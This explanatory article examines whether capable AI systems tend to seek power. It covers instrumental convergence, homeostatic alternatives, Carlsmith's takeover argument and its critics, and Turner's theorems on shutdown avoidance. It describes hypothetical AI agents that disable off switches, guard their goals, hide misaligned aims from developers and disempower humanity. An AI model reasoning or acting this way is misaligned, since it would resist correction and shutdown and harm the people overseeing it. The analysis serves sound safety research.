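# Are intelligent systems driven to maximise power and resources? Instrumental convergence and homeostasis

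## What are the two pictures of an intelligent system's drives?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether highly capable systems will tend to gather power and resources. Two machines illustrate the two pictures of an intelligent system behind this disagreement. The first machine has a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. One more paperclip would always be better, so the goal never gives the machine a reason to stop. The second is a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees. It turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that, and has nothing left to do once the room is back at 20 degrees.

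People who fear power-seeking AI tend to think of an advanced system as something like the paperclip machine, for which more resources are nearly always useful. Their critics often start from biology and control engineering, where systems keep a set of quantities within limits and stop acting once those quantities are in range. If AI systems resemble the paperclip machine, they may compete with people for control of humanity's future unless developers prevent it. This could end in disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of that control. The danger is smaller or takes another form if AI systems resemble the thermostat, and developers may then have a safer design to copy.

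### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its goals and information about the world. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a further goal. If a woman saves money to visit her sister, the visit is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will share certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and it includes money and control over computers or an army. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, whether as a means or for its own sake.

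A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. For the paperclip machine, that number is the count of paperclips. Since plans can fail, an agent also needs a way to compare plans with uncertain outcomes. A plan's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain and another has an even chance of yielding 3,000 or none, the safe plan has an expected value of 1,000 and the risky plan 1,500. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value of some quantity, so it chooses the risky plan.

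If the utility function instead scores any outcome with at least 1,000 paperclips as 1 and every other outcome as 0, the safe plan is worth 1 and the risky plan only 0.5, so the same maximiser chooses the safe plan. Its goal is now bounded, which means that an agent can fully meet it, and more of the same quantity then adds nothing or does harm. Being a maximiser therefore does not by itself imply wanting ever more of something. Even the thermostat can be described as maximising a utility function that peaks at 20 degrees and falls on either side. One of the main disputes is whether a very capable agent with such a function would behave as modestly as a thermostat.

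Many AI systems acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A reward function scores the program's states or actions. A program learning to escape a maze might gain a point at the exit and lose a little for each step. Over many attempts it settles on a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, such as which way to turn at each junction. The reward function shapes the agent during training, but the trained agent may pursue something else. An agent rewarded for opening chests, for instance, may learn to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that agents can learn unintended goals like this, but argues that no known case comes close to the scale needed for a catastrophe and that many of the cases involve very simple systems.

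Homeostasis means keeping variables such as temperature or energy near target values, called set points, by correcting deviations. A thermostat's set point might be 20 degrees. The correction usually works by negative feedback, in which a gap between the actual value and the set point triggers a response that shrinks the gap. Positive feedback widens the gap, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. An animal regulates itself, whereas a thermostat regulates a room and does nothing to maintain its own wiring. When a system keeps itself in working order, this is called self-maintenance.

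### Where the two pictures came from

The picture of an intelligent system as a maximiser comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if it maximised expected utility. An agent that breaks the rules can waste its resources for nothing. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove such flaws unless doing so took too many resources, and so to come closer to the economist's ideal of a rational agent. The theorem does not determine what the agent values, so an agent that cares only about keeping a room at 20 degrees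 can satisfy all the rules.

In an early published account of the paperclip machine, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal was to make paperclips. It would resist any attempt to alter that goal and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. His point was that artificial minds need not share human motives. He also imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel.

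The term "drives" comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He observed that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also questioned how far the pressure towards consistency goes, since an agent that never expects to meet a clever exploiter may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent.

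The other picture began in physiology. In the nineteenth century Claude Bernard argued that birds and mammals can live independently of their surroundings because they keep their internal fluids steady. Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926, using the Greek for "similar" because he wanted a term that allowed some variation. For example, he gave the normal range of human body temperature over the day as 36.3 to 37.3 degrees. Bechtel and Bich (2025), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, argue that later writers narrowed Cannon's idea to negative feedback around a fixed set point. If they are right, the household thermostat is a simplified model of a living body, and some familiar criticisms of homeostasis apply only to that simplified model.

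Those later writers were the cyberneticists, who studied control in both animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because an agent needs signals from its goal to guide what it does. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. A few years later, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener applied the same principle to the body, writing that its inner economy must contain "an assembly of thermostats" and other automatic controls.

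W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, took the idea furthest. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables, those on which its life depends, within physiological limits. A kitten may walk into an open fire, but an experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves as the fire burns up or dies down. Ashby thought that much of adult human life fits the same description. He went through the parts of a house and a car, explaining how each keeps some bodily variable steady. He had already built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat of 1947. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four linked units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents able to withstand outside disturbance.

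### Three questions that often run together

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Because such skill can serve any end, he proposes the orthogonality thesis, under which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (The name comes from geometry, where a position along one of two perpendicular axes doesn't determine the position along the other.) He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, and Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's own choosing need not be easy.

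Bostrom argues that an intelligent being would not necessarily see what is morally right and feel moved to do it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis implies neither a love of power in intelligent systems nor a distaste for it. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will have an intrinsic aversion to power.

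Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that because these models learn statistical patterns from human writing, they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A defender of the thesis could accept this, because the thesis is about all possible agents and allows some kinds of training to favour some goals. But Heylighen also thinks that an intelligence without values would have no way to judge what is relevant, and would face more possibilities than any physical computer could search, a difficulty that philosophers call the frame problem. If he is right, some of the minds that Bostrom treats as possible could never work in the real world.

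Being intelligent is different from having goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent that does not value power for its own sake may still pursue it because power helps it achieve what it does value. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such reasons. Someone can therefore hold that intelligence alone carries no drive for power and still expect an intelligent agent with a goal to seek power.

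Natural selection could produce a drive for power without any reasoning. Animals that failed to find food or escape their enemies left fewer descendants, so the animals alive today have hunger and fear built in. Bostrom would expect an intelligent alien to have motives concerning food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved. He thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Heylighen starts from a similar contrast. Organisms must work constantly to keep themselves alive, while a language model takes its goals from its users' prompts and, in his view, has no motive of its own for self-preservation or dominance.

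From this shared starting point, Bostrom and Heylighen reach opposite conclusions about danger. Bostrom argues that a mind without an evolutionary past could have goals that are bizarre by human standards, while Heylighen argues that such a mind lacks the reason to fight that living things have. But the lack of an evolutionary past rules out only drives produced by natural selection. A machine without hunger or fear could still have an instrumental reason to stop people from switching it off, if it cannot finish its task once it is off. Heylighen's reply to this objection rests on the frame problem rather than on evolution. It would also be a mistake to infer how an engineered maximiser behaves from a finding that animals rarely maximise anything.

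### Homeostasis and cooperation

Homeostasis concerns a system's own variables, not its dealings with other agents, so a homeostatic system need not be cooperative. Writers who reject the paperclip picture often mention the two together, as though a system that stops when it has enough will also cooperate. A lion sleeps once it has eaten its fill, but it still kills its prey. When Ashby checked his definition against a classification of animal behaviour by the zoologist S. J. Holmes, the self-maintaining activities included stalking, making snares, and capturing and devouring food. Ashby also asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was behaving in a better adapted way, since the soldier survived the encounter and Archimedes did not. He found the question hard to answer and said that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. Negative feedback can also serve destructive ends.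 Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrated built-in purpose with a torpedo that seeks its target.

An agent can cooperate and still want ever more, as a merchant may deal honestly with everyone and never feel rich enough. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists trade first among the ways a system might get what others own, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. An agent that cooperates only as a means to another goal will stop when cooperation no longer serves that goal. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi and which, for a time, does best by promoting human welfare. It would turn on people as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. An agent that valued human welfare for its own sake would not turn on people for this reason, though it too could be a maximiser, for which no amount of welfare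 was ever enough.

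## Why would agents with different goals all seek power?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival. But it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so a robot clever enough to see this has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning would apply to a robot that waters plants. Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion about a chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected that, unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

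The general argument starts with an agent whose goal lies some way in the future. Some conditions, such as being switched on or having money, make the agent more likely to succeed. If it recognises this, it has a reason to bring them about, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. The final step is that the same few conditions help with many different goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. All except unchanged final goals increase an agent's power, meaning the range of outcomes it can bring about.

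### How each condition helps

Survival is the simplest case. An agent that cares about what happens next year can usually do more about it if it still exists then. However, a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on the work. Bostrom thinks that for such agents, preserving the goal is more fundamental than survival.

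An agent has a reason to keep its goals because its future self will act on the goals it has then. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy the books the original loved, so the original has a strong reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make deals with it. It might discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will almost never matter. People also sometimes change their values on purpose, as when someone who doesn't especially like children decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

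Agents will usually want information because, like better reasoning, it leads to better decisions. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision with it minus the expected value of the best decision without it. When the paperclip machine chooses between a certain 1,000 paperclips and an even chance of 3,000 or none, it gambles, for an expected 1,500. If it could learn the outcome beforehand, it would gamble only when it was going to win and otherwise take the 1,000, for an expected 2,000. The information is therefore worth 500 paperclips, and the machine should not give up more than that to get it.

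An agent won't want every possible improvement to its mind. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Bostrom expects an agent's incentive to improve its mind to be very strong in one special case, where it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the whole future to its liking.

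Agents use technology to turn resources into things they want. People often gather far more than they need, and much of this comes from competition for status, friends and mates. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would have reason to keep gathering resources even without rivals, because advanced enough technology would let it turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to compute better plans for the planet or build stronger defences around it. Self-replicating spacecraft would make those resources easy to obtain, since the agent would need to build and launch only one successful probe.

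Bostrom acknowledges that his reasoning is weaker for agents without mature technology, which may find that more resources aren't worth acquiring. An agent with equally powerful competitors may find that others have already taken everything within reach, and he admits that nobody fully understands how the possible existence of such competitors would change a superintelligence's reasons. His case for unlimited acquisition therefore depends on an agent having mature technology and no serious opposition, not just intelligence.

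### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built these ideas into an argument about existential risk in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

- Developers will be able to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents, at a price they can afford.
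- They will have strong incentives to do it.
- Aligned systems, whose objectives lead them to behave as their designers intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

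Carlsmith made each claim conditional on the ones before it so that he could multiply their probabilities. He arrived at about 5 per cent in 2021 and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Two of the six claims depend directly on instrumental convergence. The usual reason to expect misaligned systems to seek power is that power helps with so many goals. The usual reason to think aligned systems will be hard to build is that it is difficult to find a useful goal that power would not help with. A critic can dispute the other four without taking a view on convergence, for instance by doubting that the technology will arrive by 2070.

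Thorstad accepts much of what Bostrom says about the usefulness of power, but objects that "instrumental convergence" is used for three different claims. The weakest is that power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest, which Carlsmith's conclusion needs, is that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

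Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get more money, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing, so their poor chances of success are not the only reason they don't try. The usefulness of power therefore doesn't determine how much of it an agent will seek or what the agent will do to get it.

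The example depends on a person having many final goals that limit one another. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have none of Thorstad's scruples to weigh against the money. Defenders of the argument for catastrophe therefore need to show that AI systems are likely to lack those scruples, or to hold them too weakly to be restrained by them.

Researchers give two main reasons why an agent might end up with a goal its designers didn't intend. The first is that nobody can write down exactly what people value, so designers reward an agent for something simpler, which can differ from what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours in order to test its drugs.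 The second reason is that an agent may learn the wrong goal in training, like the one that collected keys and ignored chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in new surroundings. Developers might not notice such a goal in time, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with the goal of disempowering people would have no reason to reveal it.

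Thorstad agrees that some errors of both kinds will escape detection, but thinks small ones would not lead to catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires an agent that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or one that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. Suppose an agent scores the loss of human control at minus one billion and each paperclip at plus one. Despite the large penalty, it would disempower humans if doing so produced two billion extra paperclips.

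He sees little reason to expect errors on that scale. Designers who had to write a goal as a simple formula might get it dramatically wrong, but language models already understand instructions and moral considerations well enough to avoid many such mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. He also expects goals to misgeneralise less as training covers a wider range of situations.

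The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because the model was answering a hypothetical question and couldn't act on its answer. An agent could also understand what people want without wanting it too, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Thorstad is more convincing about what defenders still have to show. Their examples make some misalignment very likely, but they don't show that it would be large, or in the particular direction that would make humanity's disempowerment acceptable to an agent pursuing its goals. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power, partly because such informal arguments failed to persuade sceptics.

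### Is more always better?

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions even the modest claim that vast resources would help with almost any goal. A natural view is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. One proposal compares the action with doing nothing. Sharadin's counterexample is a job applicant who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing plainly promotes his goal, but the proposal implies that it doesn't, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

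His solution is to compare actions in pairs. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal G if G is more likely given X than given Y (P(G | X) > P(G | Y)). On this view, almost anyone, whatever their goals, can have a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, but this would be alarming only if they were likely to face that choice.

Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Almost any agent would do better to seek extreme resources than to seek none, but few agents will have only those two options, and society could make this rarer still by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. The comparison that matters for danger is between extreme and moderate resources, and he denies that extreme resources are more helpful for almost every goal. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He gets the same result from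 a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more closely match that goal, since an extra dollar does not bring a millionaire's world any closer to one in which he has the gum.

Bostrom had anticipated goals like the stick of gum. He imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has apparently done so. It can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use extra resources to keep checking. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but a maximiser will continue as long as it has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant downside. Likewise, a million dollars might help the agent get the gum in the unlikely event that the shop had closed early, so the two probabilities may not be exactly equal.

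Sharadin's better reply concerns the cost of getting the resources. Having millions might help an agent with its goal, but trying to get them is harder than trying to get a moderate sum, and it can fail in more ways, some of them devastating. He makes this point even about open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi, where an agent could always use more computers. He adds that Bostrom has given no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended. (Companies may well want systems with open-ended aims such as raising profits, but then the danger comes from what developers choose to build.)

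Much of this disagreement depends on what an agent loses by acquiring power. Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent keeps acquiring resources only if it loses nothing that matters to it by doing so, and opposition from other agents is a real drawback. Sharadin's objection is therefore serious for an AI system that people can still detect and stop, but much weaker for a superintelligence that has no rivals and needs few resources to build spacecraft.

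### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They distinguish between choosing suitable means to an end and choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument concerns only means. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent never does this by abandoning a goal, because it has not yet failed to achieve the goal while it has it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

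In an online debate about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic simplified an example from the paper about a woman called Marian. She wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it. According to the paper's argument, Marian is never irrational, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't be blue if she loses the goal. Keeping the goal is then a necessary means to achieving it.

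Another commenter expressed the difference in symbols. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t. An agent might maximise the expected sum of V_0(s_t), where V_0 stands for its values today, or of V_t(s_t), where V_t stands for its values at time t. An agent that judges the whole future by today's values has a reason to protect them, while one that judges each moment by the values it will have then would, if it could, give itself very easy goals. Southan replied that the argument didn't depend on either formula, and that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything.

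In the same discussion, Southan accepted that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that AI systems might protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The paper claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent from giving up its goals. Even if that is right, it makes little difference to the maximisers that Bostrom worries about, provided they judge their plans by their current utility function. It also has little effect on the arguments about survival and resources.

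### Can the thesis predict anything?

Arepo (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that people have defined the thesis so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo thinks, the thesis predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. Arepo adds that sweeping predictions made before any data exist have a poor record. Arepo worries that forecasts of an AI takeover nevertheless rely heavily on the idea, and wants a framework better grounded in evidence.

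Bostrom thought a superintelligence would predictably pursue things like resources and security by some route or other. He never claimed that the instrumental convergence thesis would make an agent's particular actions predictable, and he expected a superintelligence to find plans that would not occur to people. A wiki entry titled *instrumental convergence* defends the usefulness of such inferences with an imaginary discovery. Someone who found a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables could tell that advanced technology had produced it without knowing what it was for, because its makers would have used cables like those for many different purposes.

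This shows that one can learn something about an agent without knowing its goal, but recognising a finished machine is easier than forecasting what an unfamiliar agent will do. Bostrom's definition refers to "a wide range" of goals and "many" intelligent agents without saying how wide or how many, so seeing whether one AI system accepts shutdown could not refute the thesis or do much to confirm it. Arepo is right about that wording, but the charge of incoherence goes too far because a researcher can turn the idea into a definite prediction. For example, an agent should interfere with its off switch more often when a shutdown would stop it finishing its task than when the task is already complete. Arepo also treats the thesis as including the further claim that the best outcomes for an arbitrary agent would probably leave people without control. That is close to the strong claim Thorstad thinks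 nobody has established, and someone can reject it and still accept that resources are useful for many goals.

### Intelligence as keeping options open

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a more radical connection between intelligence and power in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). In their model, a system needs no goal. It moves as though a force were pushing it towards states from which it could follow the greatest variety of paths within a fixed time. The force is F = T∇S, where S measures the diversity of those paths, ∇S points in the direction in which S grows fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. In their simulations, a particle moved to the middle of its box, a cart kept a pole balanced upright, and discs behaved in ways that the researchers compared to tool use and cooperation. Wissner-Gross later described intelligence itself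 as a process that tries to maximise its future freedom of action.

The physicist Hilbert Kappen objected to the mathematics, arguing that if time advances in steps and the random disturbances are the same in every state, then S is the same everywhere and the force disappears. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing in *The New Yorker*, thought the simulations far too simple to support a theory of intelligence. They also pointed out that intelligent creatures routinely close off options. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape, and people who marry deliberately limit their future choices without being any less intelligent. Bostrom's thesis avoids this objection because an agent that values options only as a means will give them up when doing so serves its final goal.

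## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, a system keeps its options open because the model's equation makes it do so. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) considers agents with other goals. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is the best choice for most of the reward functions an agent could have. An earlier formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had assumed that an agent's utility depends on resources. Turner and colleagues dropped that assumption, and several later theorems build on their work. How much these results tell us about real AI systems depends largely on what "most reward functions" means.

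### The model and its definition of power

A Markov decision process is a simplified mathematical model of an agent acting in the world. It consists of a set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and dodges ghosts, the state is everything on the screen and the actions are the directions the player can move in. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states rather than to actions, and assume that the number of states is finite and that the agent always knows which one it is in.

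The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards matter. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy gives the agent the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function, work out how well an agent could do at it from a given state, and take the average:

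POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state and R is a reward function drawn at random from a probability distribution. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect from s onwards. E is the average over the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so its choices can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

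Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to any one of three states and stay there will choose the best. The highest of three draws is 3/4 on average, so this agent's power is 3/4. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

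Turner's introduction to the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, uses a small game to show why discounting matters. The agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Each of the three is permanent once chosen. An agent that cares only about the next step compares candy with waiting, so its power is 2/3, and waiting is best for half of the reward functions. A very patient agent compares the three lasting outcomes. Its power is 3/4, and waiting is best for two thirds of the reward functions, because two of the three outcomes require waiting.

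### What the theorems state

According to the first of the two main theorems, states with more options have more power for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "more options" using the pattern of visits each policy produces, meaning how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. State A has at least as many options as state B if, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every pattern available from B is also available from A. For example, a room with two exits has at least as many options as a similar room with one.

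The other main theorem covers an agent choosing between two actions, each leading to a part of the environment that the agent can't reach any other way. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. Both theorems hold for every discount rate.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetries these theorems need, so they prove a further result for agents so patient that they care only about their long-run average reward. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any one of those states, the agent will settle in a different one under most reward functions. Shutdown is usually one such state, and an agent can't leave it, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on a "game over" screen,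 while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes.

"Most" has a technical meaning in all these results. One option is better than another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function you start with, at least as many of the possible ways to reassign its rewards to the states favour the first option as favour the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that can end in only three ways: the player dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Death gets the 10 in two of these and a piece of fruit gets it in the other four, so staying alive is best in most of them.

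This counts all six assignments equally, but a game designer wouldn't be equally likely to choose each one. Turner and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. We therefore can't infer a probability from "most" without an assumption about how agents come to have their goals.

The theorems also don't imply that an optimal agent always moves towards the state with the most power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are independent and drawn from the same uniform distribution, the more powerful state is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, people save money in order to spend it, and someone who only saved would never buy anything they wanted.

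### How the odds depend on the source of the goal

Suppose an agent cares only about which end state it reaches. It can reach four, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the probability falls to 1/100. This happens because there are more alternatives, and it doesn't require the agent to dislike shutdown or value survival.

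Now suppose training has taught the agent to value shutdown at 0.9, while the other rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best if all the others fall below 0.9. With three alternatives, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the agent will probably choose shutdown. If training raises the value of shutdown to 2, which is higher than the value of any other state, the agent will choose it every time, even with a million alternatives.

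The theorem is still true in both cases, because for every training process that favours shutdown there are three other possible processes, each favouring a different one of the remaining end states by the same amount. But developers don't choose among the four at random. The figure of 1/4 came from assuming that all the states' rewards were drawn in the same way, so it no longer applies once that assumption is dropped.

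A mild preference for shutdown can still be outweighed by a large number of alternatives. If shutdown has a reward of 0.9 and 99 alternatives have rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that shutdown is best is about 3 in 100,000. That would be worrying if a real agent's values over many unfamiliar outcomes resembled independent random draws. Independence is a strong assumption, since an agent that dislikes one kind of outcome will usually dislike similar ones too.

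### From optimal agents to trained ones

Another problem is that real agents don't follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues' formula measures an agent's power by what the best possible policy could achieve, even if the agent has no way of finding that policy. As they point out, some series of choices would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

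Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a reward function, but they needn't be. For example, a program could take a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1 and towards the fruit otherwise. It doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A program that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost can't be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if each setting that leads to one set of outcomes can be rearranged in n distinct ways that lead to another set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

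They apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game set in a temple full of traps and treasure. After 1,000 steps, an agent could be looking at far more screens outside the first room than inside it, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximised the reward of its final screen would leave the room. Whether a trained agent leaves depends on how good its training is. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better can be retargeted. If it learns to stay because the key in the first room earns more than the sword further on, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword.

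From this Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced methods will produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward. The first claim is plausible, because a method that could teach only one task would be of little use. But a developer who can aim a system at many goals can also aim it at harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't predict which settings developers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world.

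Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the choice of goal more directly. They consider every goal that would have produced the behaviour an agent showed in training. In one experiment by other researchers, an agent learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Its training was compatible with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

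Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it may be able to revisit other states and collect a reward each time. Shutdown is therefore the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of any state a patient agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states makes carrying on the better choice. The swap doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training, because it never visited either state there. If there are n states that the agent could revisit often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

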